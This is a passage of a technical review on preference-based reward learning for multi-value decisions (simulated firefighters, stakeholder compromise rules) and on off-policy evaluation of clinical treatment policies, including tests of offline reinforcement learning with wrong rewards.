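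The method, called SVSL-P, sorts the firefighters into clusters and gives each cluster its own weights. It assumes that everybody shares one grounding. The program alternates between two steps:

- It assigns each firefighter to the cluster whose weights best predict that person's overall preferences.
- It refits the shared grounding and every cluster's weights to the answers, giving priority to the grounding. It also pushes the clusters' predictions apart, so that it doesn't use several clusters where one would do.

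If two clusters end up with weights within 0.05 of each other, the program merges them. Meanwhile, it trains a single policy for all clusters that takes the weights as an input, as Bansal and Sharma's does. Throughout training, it keeps querying the firefighters about new trajectories from this policy. The simulator makes this online loop possible, since nobody can run it in a real fire.

The experiment had 15 artificial firefighters, three for each of five sets of weights. The table compares SVSL-P with a version that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, and with PbMORL, an earlier method that learns policies for all possible weights without clustering. The first three columns show how many held-out answers each method predicted correctly. The last two describe the policies for the clusters, averaged over ten runs.

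| Method | Overall preference | Professionalism | Proximity | Area | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparisons | 91.5% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 0 | 46.7 |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 86.3% | 92.0% | 31.4 | 1.2 |
| SVSL-P | 96.8% | 96.7% | 95.1% | 38.8 | 0.2 |
| Training on the true rewards | – | – | – | 40.5 | 0 |

The area is the size of the region between the policies and zero when each policy's total professionalism is plotted against its total proximity. A larger area means the policies offer better trade-offs. The largest loss is the furthest the policies fall short of the best policy for any set of weights.

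SVSL-P clearly did best, and it found four or five clusters where the true number was five. Its policies came close to the best ones, although fewer than half matched one exactly. In some runs, two clusters with different preference weights ended up with the same policy.

In the first row, which matters most for offline learning, the reward learned from fixed comparisons predicted 91.5% of overall preferences, nearly as many as PbMORL's, but the policies trained with it were useless. An area of zero means that no policy achieved a positive total on both values. A step can lower the total by at most 1 and an episode ends after 50 steps, so a loss of 46.7 means that, for some weights, the policy spent most of its time on pointless or disastrous actions. The policies trained in the simulator with unlimited exploration, so a lack of data on the effects of actions can't explain the failure. Holgado-Sánchez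 and colleagues attribute it to the learned reward failing to generalize to the new situations the policies reached.

This is strong evidence against judging a reward by its accuracy on recorded comparisons. It is weaker evidence that new trajectories solved the problem, because SVSL-P also used far more answers. The fixed set contained 100 training pairs per question for each firefighter, or 4,500 answers in all. With the published settings, SVSL-P used 300 pairs for each of 11 firefighters every 500 steps for 200,000 steps, or about 1.3 million comparisons with three answers each. A test with equal numbers of answers would separate the effect of new trajectories from the effect of more answers. Only programs can answer that many questions, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications will need fewer.

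The second task was harder. A simulated car had to reach its destination while respecting pedestrians and avoiding bumpy roads, and 28 artificial users weighed arrival, safety and comfort differently. SVSL-P predicted 90.8% of their overall preferences but only 74.8% of their comparisons on comfort. So a method can predict people's overall choices well while learning one of the values behind them poorly. Someone who then gave comfort more weight would be relying more on the value that the method learned worst.

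### What artificial firefighters can prove

Testing whether a method can recover a firefighter's weights requires knowing the true weights, which are unknown for real firefighters. If a method can't recover weights that researchers set themselves, it is unlikely to recover those of real people. The two studies show that recovery is possible when firefighters behave as the model assumes.

The artificial firefighters add up reward step by step, trade one value against the other at a constant rate, and all use the same definition of "professionalism". Experiments with them can't show that any real person does the same. Real firefighters may hold rules that no number of saved lives would outweigh, such as never entering a building without a partner. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that weights can't express every value system and suggest letting the weights depend on the context.

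A method can also recover a mistaken grounding perfectly. The single-firefighter study describes evacuation as less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but its reward formula subtracts 0.1 from the professionalism of evacuation when knowledge is good and nothing when it is poor. This looks like a small slip. A learned reward that reproduces it still counts as accurate, because the test compares learned rewards only with the formula.

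Other numbers in the grounding were chosen without measurement. Aggressive suppression has a proximity reward of 0.5 in the study of single firefighters and 0.7 in the study of groups. In the decision above, a firefighter with a weight of 0.4 evacuates if this reward is 0.5 and suppresses the fire if it is 0.7. A fire service would have to ask experienced people for such numbers, and they could easily disagree by that much.

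Some of this work has started outside firefighting. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite user studies that try to ground four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' choices and treating people fairly. They have also tested a related method on real preferences, but only for one-off decisions. They say that experiments with real data on sequences of decisions are still to come.

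### Whose comparisons count

The participants in both studies were all firefighters. Professionalism, as the simulation defines it, partly protects firefighters, while occupants bear most of the risk when a crew holds back. Occupants would presumably put nearly all the weight on proximity. The public, which pays for the service, might prefer a weighting between those of the firefighters and the occupants, since a city that loses firefighters has fewer for the next fire.

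Splitting the reward helps here because different people can answer different questions. Firefighters know best whether an action is good practice or likely to save someone. Residents have as much right as firefighters to an opinion on how much risk a crew should take to save a stranger, because that is a question about values. The split works only if both groups mean the same thing by each value. An occupant might consider it unprofessional to leave anyone behind, in which case the two groups also disagree about the grounding.

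Collecting victims' views is also hard. Nobody can interview people during a fire, and those who die can't take part afterwards. Survivors may approve of risky rescues partly because theirs succeeded. Residents could answer in advance, but most have never been in a burning building.

Pooling everyone's answers hides disagreement. Suppose 12 of 15 firefighters have a weight of 0.9 on professionalism and prefer to contain the fire, while the other three have a weight of 0.2 and prefer to evacuate. Containment gets 80% of the pooled labels, so a reward model fitted to them puts its reward about 1.4 higher than that of evacuation. The result would be the same if all 15 were individually unsure and each chose containment 80% of the time, so the fitted rewards don't distinguish a group that mildly favours containment from one in which three people prefer to evacuate.

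Averaging the weights doesn't solve this. The average weight on professionalism is 0.76, and containment scores highest, at 0.66. If the two groups were the same size, the average weight would be 0.55 and aggressive suppression would score highest, although it is nobody's first choice. It could be a fair compromise or a half-measure that both groups consider bad practice, and the average doesn't show which.

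SVSL-P learns a separate policy for each cluster, which keeps the disagreement visible. This suits route planning, where each driver can follow a different policy, but a fire gets only one response. If each commander used their own cluster's policy, an occupant's chance of rescue would depend on which commander was on duty. That may already be the case, but the software would formalize it.

Someone therefore has to choose a rule for combining the clusters. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) proposes a framework that makes this choice explicit. It treats everyone affected by a decision as a stakeholder and learns a separate reward, between 0 and 1, for each. A prediction model estimates how likely each outcome is after each action, which gives every stakeholder an expected reward for every action. A compromise rule then selects one action.

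Two of their rules can be applied to the firefighting decision. *Maximin* picks the action whose worst score among the groups is highest. For the groups with weights of 0.2 and 0.9, the worst scores are 0.19 for evacuation, 0.52 for suppression and 0.32 for containment, so the rule picks suppression whatever the groups' sizes. The *Nash bargaining solution* picks the action with the largest product of the groups' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If that fallback is worth 0 to both, the products are 0.16, 0.31 and 0.24, which again favors suppression. With 12 firefighters against three, averaging the weights led to containment, so the choice of rule changes what the crew does.

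Maximin also depends on the scale of each group's scores. If the safety-minded group rated everything half as high, its scores would be 0.10 for evacuation, 0.30 for suppression and 0.37 for containment. Maximin would then switch to containment, that group's favourite, so a group could get the option it prefers just by scoring everything lower. The Nash products would all halve, so suppression would still win. Vineis and colleagues put all rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, but this doesn't ensure that a score of 0.5 means the same to a firefighter as to an occupant. They also assume that stakeholders report their preferences honestly, and leave strategic answers to future work.

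They tested the framework on loan decisions, with a bank, an applicant and a regulator as stakeholders, and on data from a trial of home visits for infants, with a healthcare provider, a policy maker and a parent. In the loan test, strategies that served a single goal tended to do well on measures such as accuracy but worse on fairness between groups. A better prediction model improved accuracy and profit without clearly changing how the compromise rules compared with one another, which is plausible because stakeholders can still disagree about what matters when predictions improve.

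Neither test involved an emergency, and the researchers wrote the stakeholders' rewards themselves and added random noise. So the results, much like the tests with artificial firefighters, show how the rules behave when the preferences are known, but not that the bank, the parent or anyone else would accept the outcome.

The framework also requires a judgement about whose interests count. It scores each compromise rule on several measures, such as accuracy and fairness, and picks the rule with the best weighted total, so somebody has to set the weights. At a fire service this would probably be management, unless residents and crews have a formal say.

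### Choices under real danger

Even if real firefighters answered all the questions, they would do so in front of a screen. *Towards an Emotion-Aware Metaverse* (2025), which describes a virtual fire drill for ships' crews, notes that a real fire would cause fear and stress, which could affect performance. The simulator it proposes is meant to recognise trainees' emotions as well as their mistakes. *Immersive virtual worlds* (2019), on safety training, reports a recommendation that virtual environments include more than sight and sound to produce realistic behaviour. It found little research on whether adding other sensations, such as heat or smell, changes what people do.

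This objection applies more strongly to learning from behaviour than to learning from comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning treats every regular pattern in somebody's actions as a sign of what they value. If a firefighter holds back from a severe fire out of fear, the method will give professionalism a high weight. If the same firefighter runs calmly into a simulated fire because it can't hurt them, the method will give professionalism a low weight. Either set of weights may not match the values the firefighter would defend afterwards.

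People making a comparison judge what should have happened, and they may well judge better in a calm setting. Few fire services would want a policy to copy what people do in a panic. But people in a calm setting may misjudge what a crew can manage. Someone at a desk may prefer a rescue that depends on ten minutes of precise work in heat and smoke, and may underestimate the importance of the risk because they don't face it themselves.

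Fire services could check firefighters' comparisons of simulated responses by asking the same firefighters to compare recordings of incidents they attended. If one set of weights predicted both kinds of answers, the simulated comparisons would be more credible. The check would not cover situations that nobody on the crew has experienced.

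## Estimating a policy's value from records

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from records of other people's decisions, so nobody has to try the policy out.

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of the 1,000 patients in the invented record would have had a good course if all of them had received an early vasopressor. Only 190 did, and 113 of those (59%) had a good course. That figure underestimates the rate for the whole group because most of the 190 were severe cases. The estimators below correct for this in different ways.

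### Reweighting the records

*Importance sampling* gives each record a weight according to how much likelier its actions are under the new policy $\pi$ than under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$:

$$\rho_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_i\, R(\tau_i)$$

Doctors gave the early vasopressor to 40 of 750 mild patients (5.3%), so each of those 40 has a weight of 18.75. They gave it to 150 of 250 severe patients (60%), who each have a weight of 1.67. Everyone else has a weight of zero, because the new policy would never have treated them as the doctors did. With a reward of 1 for a good course, the estimate is

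$$\frac{38 \times 18.75 + 75 \times 1.67}{1000} \approx 0.84$$

which is the severity-adjusted success rate. If nobody had recorded severity, the estimated chance of getting the vasopressor would be 19% for every patient and every weight would be 5.26. The estimate would then be $113 \times 5.26 / 1000 \approx 0.59$, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

The correction makes the estimate depend heavily on a few people. One more bad course among the 40 mild patients would lower it by 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for one more among the 150 severe patients. The *effective sample size*, $(\sum \rho_i)^2 / \sum \rho_i^2$, is the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative, which here is 69.

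*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights and not by the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i\, R(\tau_i)}{\sum_i \rho_i}$$

This doesn't change the result in the example, because the weights add up to 1,000. But suppose the hospital applies the same weights to another 1,000 patients. By chance, 50 of the mild cases received the vasopressor, and 48 of those 50 did well, while the severe cases were as before. Plain importance sampling gives a success rate of 102.5%. The weighted version gives 86%, but it has a bias that shrinks as records accumulate.

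Neither version of importance sampling works when one group of patients never received the treatment being evaluated. For "high dose for everyone", only the ten mild patients who got the high dose count, each with a weight of 75. Plain importance sampling gives 0.75, as if every severe patient would do badly. The weighted version gives 1.00, as if severe patients would do as well as mild ones. The only warning is that the weights add up to 750 instead of 1,000, which means that for a quarter of the patients, the data include no similar patient who got the high dose.

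### Eighteen decisions in a row

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluation needs less coverage than training, because the records only have to cover what the policy being tested would do. For a long stay, they still have to cover a lot.

If a policy always picks the same action, and a hospital stay involves a decision every four hours, 18 in total, then doctors who choose that action 80% of the time at each step have a $0.8^{18}$, or 1.8%, probability of matching the policy throughout the stay. About 18 of 1,000 records would therefore count towards the estimate, and the rest would have a weight of zero. If the doctors chose that action only 50% of the time, the expected number of matching records in 1,000 would be 0.004.

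Policies that choose at random among good options do only slightly better. Suppose doctors give a drug half the time at each step. After 18 steps, 1,000 of their records are worth about 490 for evaluating a policy that gives the drug 60% of the time, and about four for evaluating one that gives it 80% of the time.

A common remedy is to *soften* the policy so that it picks its preferred action 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the others, which keeps any record from having a weight of exactly zero. This does little to solve the length problem, because a record with even one action the policy doesn't prefer usually still has less than a hundredth of the weight of a record with none.

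Another remedy, *per-decision* importance sampling, weights each reward only by the ratios for decisions made before it. This helps when rewards arrive during the stay. If the only reward is survival or a rating at the end, the product still includes all 18 ratios.

Analysts usually estimate the behaviour policy by fitting a model that predicts the doctors' choices. A small error in the estimated probability of a rare choice matters because a record's weight is divided by that probability. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) raises any probability below one in 10,000 to that value. This prevents infinite weights, but a single decision can still multiply a record's weight by thousands.

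### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) doesn't weight records at all. It learns the total reward to expect after each action if the new policy makes all later decisions:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')\Big]$$

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) replaces the maximum over next actions in the training formula for $Q$ with the value of the action the new policy would choose. It first fits a regression to the immediate rewards. It then adds the current prediction for the next state to each recorded reward and fits again, repeating this about as many times as there are steps in a patient's stay. The policy's estimated value is the average prediction over the patients' first states.

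FQE uses every recorded step, even from stays that later depart from the policy. It doesn't need the behaviour policy, but it does need a regression model that can represent the true values. In the invented record, with one decision per patient, FQE just estimates the success rate in each cell and gives $0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.50 \approx 0.84$ for the early vasopressor. For the high dose it gives $0.75 + 0.25c$, where $c$ is the model's prediction, unsupported by data, of the success rate for severe patients.

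FQE is also slow because every candidate policy needs its own series of regressions. Reporting the values computed during training is faster, but those estimates are too optimistic because training favors actions with high estimated values. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, a study of 44,894 stroke patients, Rhee (2026) found that they exceeded FQE's estimates by a factor of 5 to 131 across about 450 training runs.

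### Two chances to be right

The *doubly robust* estimator starts with the fitted values and uses the weighted records to correct their errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[ \hat V(s_0) + \sum_t \rho_{0:t}\big(r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big) \Big]$$

Here $\rho_{0:t}$ is the product of the ratios up to step $t$, $\hat V(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over the new policy's actions, and future rewards are not discounted. The term in round brackets is the amount by which a step turned out better than the model predicted. If the fitted values are right, this term averages to zero whatever the weights, and if they are wrong, correct weights make the weighted terms cancel the error on average.

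For the early vasopressor, we can make each part ignore severity in turn:

| Fitted values | Weights | Starting value | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use severity | Use severity | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Ignore severity | Use severity | 0.59 | +0.24 | 0.84 |
| Use severity | Ignore severity | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Ignore severity | Ignore severity | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

If severity is missing from the record, both parts have to ignore it, so the last row applies. Importance sampling and FQE would also give 0.59. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which tests sepsis policies in a learned simulation, argues that neither weighting nor simulation is enough alone, but that agreement between them is stronger evidence. This is true for errors that only one of them makes. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) treats agreement only as a diagnostic, because the estimators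 share assumptions.

Over many steps, the doubly robust estimator can also perform worse than either of its parts. The weights in the correction can become as extreme as those in importance sampling, and they multiply every error in the fitted values.

### Tests against a known answer

Researchers can check an estimate only if they know the policy's true value, which in practice requires a simulator. Tang and Wiens ran the standard early test in 2021. They trained 96 policies on 10,000 simulated sepsis patients, varying network size and training length, and ranked the policies using another 10,000. A perfect ranking would have a rank correlation of 1 with the true values.

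| Method | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Simulation in a learned dynamics model | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |
| Values from training | below 0.3 |

The doubly robust method sometimes gave its top rank to a policy whose value was more than 0.5 below the best, on a scale from −1 (death) to 1 (survival). Each estimator in the first four rows usually had a nearly optimal policy in its top five. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest narrowing the candidates with weighted importance sampling, which takes little compute, and then running FQE on the best 24 or so. This worked about as well as running FQE on all 96, as long as there were at least 1,000 patients.

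These conditions were much easier than a hospital's because the simulated doctors chose treatments completely at random, which gave the data full coverage and no confounding. When the data came from a nearly optimal policy, which is closer to real practice, the choice of policy tended to be slightly worse.

*Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a different order in ICU-Sepsis, the simulator with transitions from real records. The root-mean-square error, a measure of how far the estimates typically were from the true value, was 0.053 for weighted importance sampling, 0.323 for FQE, 0.351 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.412 for plain importance sampling.

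The two results may not conflict, because they measure different things. In the 2026 test, FQE's estimates were about 0.32 too low on average and varied by only 0.018 between trials. If FQE underestimates every policy by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly. But a hospital that compares such an estimate with its own observed survival rate would reject a good policy, and an error in the other direction would make it accept a bad one. The small variation between trials does not reveal either error. In ICU-Sepsis, survival rates under random treatment and the best policy differ by only 10 percentage points, so even the error of 0.053 is about half that difference, assuming the test kept the simulator's usual reward.

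Xie and colleagues were promoting their own estimator, which had about half the error of weighted importance sampling (0.027). It compares how often the two policies would bring any patient to a given state at a given step, instead of multiplying ratios along each patient's path. Two patients who reach the same state by different routes therefore share one weight. This is a sensible way to reduce the length problem, but it requires patients to share states. Real patients with dozens of continuous measurements almost never do, and Xie and colleagues leave that case to future work.

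Confidence intervals can also mislead, even when they are narrow. An interval usually reflects how much the estimate would vary in another sample from the same source, and a biased estimator can vary very little. On the sepsis task in *PERRY* (2025), a study of such intervals, some intervals meant to have 95% coverage were less than 0.01 wide and missed the true value, while another was over 100 billion wide. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* is therefore too generous in suggesting that a narrow interval centred above the behaviour policy's value is a sign that deployment is safe.

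### A gain that disappeared

These problems combined in Rhee's stroke study, which used records from 20 Korean hospitals. The study covered six options for drugs that prevent further clots, with two decisions per patient. Even with only two decisions, the effective sample size was 0.21% of the 44,894 patients, or about 94 people, partly because doctors chose the most common option 35 times as often as the rarest. Rhee's proposed checklist requires an effective sample size of at least 10% before using importance sampling.

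That left FQE, which estimated that the learned policy beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The reward was based on disability three months after the stroke, with a penalty for early worsening. Rhee then subtracted from each outcome what a separate model predicted from the patient's condition on admission. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both differences are clinically tiny, since one level on the disability scale corresponds to 0.167 in reward.

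Rhee concludes that the original reward largely measured how ill patients were to begin with. This is plausible but incomplete. A prediction from admission data is the same whatever treatment follows, so subtracting it should not change the gap in value between two fixed policies. FQE may have failed to separate severity from treatment, perhaps because the prediction used 743 admission variables and the policy's state had only 421. Rhee also appears to have trained a new policy for each reward, so the two figures may describe different policies. The subtraction can also remove some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate. Even with these caveats, a gain that disappears under such a change is poor evidence for a new treatment policy.

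Missing data are another source of bias. In the sepsis records used by *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025), about 72% of patients lacked a complete 48-hour trajectory, mostly because they left intensive care early. Doctors discharge patients who are doing well, so an analyst who drops the incomplete stays loses many of the cases in which treatment worked fastest. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, finds that evaluation is largely inconsistent between studies and calls for a standard benchmark.

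### Estimating how people would rate a policy

So far the reward has been a number that a program can compute at every step, which Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) call an *environment reward*. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, they instead ask how people would judge a new policy's results, for example how satisfied patients would be.

Human ratings are harder to estimate. They usually arrive once, at the end, so importance sampling needs the full product of ratios and FQE has almost nothing to learn from at earlier steps. They are scarce because each one requires a person to go through the whole procedure. They also depend on things outside the recorded state, such as personal preferences or how active the patient was that day, so two identical recorded courses can get different ratings.

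Their method, OPEHF, turns the final rating into a reward for each step so that ordinary estimators can use it:

1. Train a network to compress the course of events up to each step into a short code. The codes must contain enough information to reconstruct the states, the environment rewards and the final rating.
2. Train a second network to split each final rating $G$ into amounts $\hat r_t$ for the individual steps, with $\sum_t \gamma^t \hat r_t = G$. The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.
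3. Many splits have the right total, so also push each $\hat r_t$ towards $(1-\gamma)G'$ for the steps with the most similar codes, where $G'$ is the rating of the trajectory that a similar step came from.
4. Run importance sampling, FQE or another estimator on the amounts.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, if a step's closest neighbours come from trajectories rated 8 and 6, its estimated reward is pulled towards 0.08 and 0.06. A constant reward of 0.08 per step adds up to a discounted total of about 8 over a very long course.

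Gao and colleagues prove that per-step rewards reduce the variance of importance sampling under certain conditions. The proof applies to the true rewards, but OPEHF has to estimate them. If it assigns reward to the wrong steps, its estimate of the policy's value has lower variance but is biased.

#### Brain stimulation

The first experiment involved four people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in their brains. Every two seconds, a policy set the strength of the electrical stimulation within limits set by clinicians. The environment reward penalised both a brain signal associated with symptoms and strong stimulation, which drains the battery. Each session lasted at least ten minutes and ended with a human score, weighted half on the patient's satisfaction rating, a quarter on hand speed and a quarter on tremor.

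There were six policies to evaluate for each patient. Gao and colleagues tested every policy on the patient for more than 100 minutes, so the true values were known, which is unusual in this field. The ethics board and the American regulator had approved the device's use, and clinicians had screened out policies that didn't work reasonably well.

The environment reward was a poor guide to the human score. Across the six policies, the rank correlations between them were −0.2, −0.6, 0.09 and 0.09 for the four patients, and the linear correlations were all negative. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the environment reward consisting only of penalties, but that can't be the reason, because adding a constant to a score never changes a correlation. Unless they entered the penalties as positive amounts, the policies that did better by the environment reward tended to do worse by the human score,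 though six policies per patient are too few to be sure.

#### Tutoring

The second experiment used five years of data from 1,288 students in a university statistics course. For each of 12 problems, the software had the student work alone, work with hints or read the solution. The environment reward was 1 for a correct answer. The "human" score was the student's improvement between two exams, so it measured learning rather than opinion. The experiment used data from the first four years to estimate the value of four policies used with 140 students in the fifth year.

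The table compares OPEHF with the simplest alternative, which assigns the whole score to the last step. The stimulation figures are averages over the four patients. Regret is the difference in value between the best policy and the top-ranked one, as a share of the best policy's value.

| Estimator | Stimulation: error | Stimulation: rank correlation | Tutoring: rank correlation | Tutoring: regret |
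|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.66 → 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.80 | 0.36 → 0.41 |
| FQE | 0.76 → 0.34 | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.40 → 0.47 | 0.41 → 0.41 |
| Doubly robust | 1.12 → 0.21 | 0.56 → 0.73 | 0.40 → 0.53 | 0.41 → 0.41 |

In the stimulation experiment, OPEHF clearly improved the estimates and the rankings. Regret was around 5% with or without it, since several policies were almost equally good.

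The tutoring results are more worrying. Importance sampling with OPEHF ranked the four policies almost correctly, yet its first choice was on average 41% worse than the best policy. A high rank correlation can hide a mistake about which policy is best, and that is mostly what matters to someone who has to pick one. The true values were also uncertain, with only about 35 students per policy.

Still, these tests involve real people and known answers, which is very rare. They also show that an accurate estimate of the programmed reward could have been nearly useless for predicting patients' results on the human score. Gao and colleagues studied scores from the participants themselves. They expect the method would need substantial changes to handle judgements by third parties such as clinicians, who may disagree with one another.

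### Scoring a policy with its own reward

A learned reward is an easy way around sparse ratings because it scores every step of every record. But an estimate based on that reward shows only that the policy scores well on the reward it was trained to optimize.

Take the two reward models from the earlier example, which fitted every label equally well but gave the high dose in severe patients a reward of 0.0 and −4.0. The first model's best policy gives everyone the high dose. The second model's best policy gives it only to mild patients and gives severe ones the early vasopressor. We can compute the values exactly, without any estimation error:

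| Policy | Value under the first reward | Value under the second reward |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctors did | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| High dose for everyone | 1.875 | 0.875 |
| High dose if mild, early vasopressor if severe | 1.625 | 1.625 |

Each policy ranks first under its own reward. A team that had trained only the first model would report that its policy far outperforms the doctors, and even a perfect estimator would give the same result. The learned reward also hides the gap in the data, because it assigns a score to a case that nobody has seen.

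Policies can't be ranked by comparing each one's value under its own reward. Preferences between stays of equal length don't determine the level of the reward. Adding 1 to the reward at every step leaves those preferences unchanged but raises a policy's value by 18 over an 18-step stay. If one policy scores 20 under its reward and another scores 5 under a different reward, the scores therefore don't show which policy is better for patients.

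An evaluation that uses the same reward as training can't detect an error in that reward, even if the two use separate models. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* fits its FQE models separately from the value function that selects the treatments, which is good practice for avoiding over-optimistic values but doesn't solve this problem.

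### Outcomes left out of training

The most direct solution is to estimate an outcome under each policy that the reward model never used, such as 90-day survival or readmission. The same formulas apply, with the outcome in place of the reward. Policies trained on different rewards can then be compared on the same measure. CN-PR regressed patients' outcomes on their distance from each policy for the same purpose.

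Rhee checked whether any of the treatments reduced further strokes, an outcome the reward did not include. Among 32,583 patients, none of the comparisons between treatments showed a significant reduction. The check compared single treatments, not the learned policy, but it is a useful warning because these drugs are meant to prevent further strokes.

*DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, links value estimates to outcomes indirectly. It measures how mortality and blood markers varied with the estimated values of patients treated by doctors, then uses that relationship to convert a new policy's value into predicted outcomes. Clinicians can interpret these results more easily, but the conversion is risky because a low value among the doctors' patients may mostly reflect severe illness on arrival. A policy that raises the value by choosing a different treatment won't necessarily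 lower mortality by as much as the difference between sicker and healthier patients.

The outcome used to evaluate the policy also has to be absent from training. If the people who labeled the data had read how each stay ended, the reward already reflects survival, so survival is only a partly independent test of the policy.

A harder problem is that no single outcome captures what the experts wanted, which is why their comparisons were needed. Suppose they rightly prefer a policy that spares many patients weeks on a ventilator but very slightly lowers the survival rate. Judged on survival alone, that policy looks worse than the alternative. Reporting several outcomes shows the trade-off, but someone still has to decide which policy is better overall.

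### Fresh expert comparisons

Experts can make that decision directly by comparing the new policy's courses of treatment with usual care. They need pairs that played no part in fitting the reward. With recorded patients, importance weights can turn their answers into an estimated win rate:

$$\hat W = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i\, y_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the expert prefers record $i$ to a randomly drawn record of usual care, 0 if the expert prefers the random record, and 0.5 for a tie. The formula does not use the learned reward, so the win rate can be used to compare policies trained on different rewards. It can also reflect goals that no outcome variable measures.

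Expert comparisons take time. In the invented record, 84% of patients would have a good course on the early vasopressor, compared with 78% under the doctors' actual choices. If experts always prefer a good course to a bad one and call everything else a tie, the win rate is only 53%. Distinguishing that from 50% would take about 350 comparisons, or nearly 12 hours at two minutes each, even if all comparisons counted equally. Only 190 patients received the drug, and their weights are very uneven, so this record is too small for a reliable answer. Survival and readmission, by contrast, are usually already on file for every patient.

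Any flaw in the weights also affects fresh comparisons. If the records omit severity, the vasopressor patients shown to the experts will be sicker than average, and the policy will lose comparisons that it should win.

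## Testing whether the learned reward is right

The learned reward needs to be tested separately from the policy, because a policy can be preferred to usual care in new comparisons even if its reward is wrong. An offline policy's performance depends on the data as well as the reward. If the recorded care was good and training keeps the policy close to it, many different rewards will produce a decent policy.

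### Training without a reward

Before testing OPRL, Shin and colleagues checked how much the reward matters in the usual benchmarks. They took 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of simulated tasks, and replaced every reward either with zero or with the dataset's average reward. They then trained policies on the altered data and scored them with the true reward. The table shows six of the tasks.

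| Task | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot (HalfCheetah), medium data | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| Running robot, expert data | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 | 0% |
| Hopping robot, medium data | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Merging traffic, random data | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 | 57.7% |
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
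| Larger maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |

The last column takes the best score possible without the true reward and measures how far it falls short:

$$\frac{\max\big(J_{\text{true}} - \max(J_{\text{constant}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}),\ 0\big)}{J_{\text{true}} - \min(J_{\text{constant}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}})}$$

This measure differs from the share of the score lost. In the small maze, the score drops by 46%, which is 87% of the way down to a random policy's score.

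Ten of the 17 tasks lost less than 5% on this measure. On four of the five hopping datasets, the constant reward beat the true one. Only five tasks reached the 20% that Shin and colleagues required for a useful test of reward learning.

The OPRL results show how misleading the other tasks can be. On the running robot's medium data, the learned reward scored 103, on a scale where the true reward gives 100 and a random policy 0. The constant reward scored 97.5 on the same data, so the high score is little evidence that the learned reward is right. On the hopping robot's medium data, the learned reward scored 93.6 and the constant about 103.6, so using the preference labels gave a worse result than ignoring them.

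Imitation is part of the explanation. The algorithm in this audit, advantage-weighted regression, copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that did better than expected. If every reward is zero, no action does better than any other, so all get equal weight and the policy just copies the data. Copying is enough when an expert produced the data, but it fails in the mazes, where the recorded ball travels between random places and the policy learns to do the same.

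### Good policies from wrong rewards

Some policies trained on wrong rewards do much better than the behaviour they learned from, so imitation can't fully explain their performance. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies to study this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

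The hopping robot's true reward is for staying upright and moving forward, so the reversed reward penalises both. The table gives results for ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm that evaluates a policy using a worst-case estimate of its value. An expert scores about 100, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

| Source of the policy | Score, medium data | Steps before falling, medium data | Score, data from several policies |
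|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | 44.3 | 457 | 15.0 |
| Imitation | 53.3 | 541 | 26.7 |
| True reward | 84.8 | 808 | 101.5 |
| Zero reward | 94.0 | 1,000 | 65.7 |
| Random reward | 92.3 | 999 | 77.2 |
| Reversed reward | 91.5 | 998 | 48.1 |

On the medium data, a policy penalized in training for hopping forward hops forward about twice as well as the recorded robot and hardly ever falls. On the more varied data, policies trained on the wrong rewards still beat imitation, but they do far worse than policies trained on the true reward.

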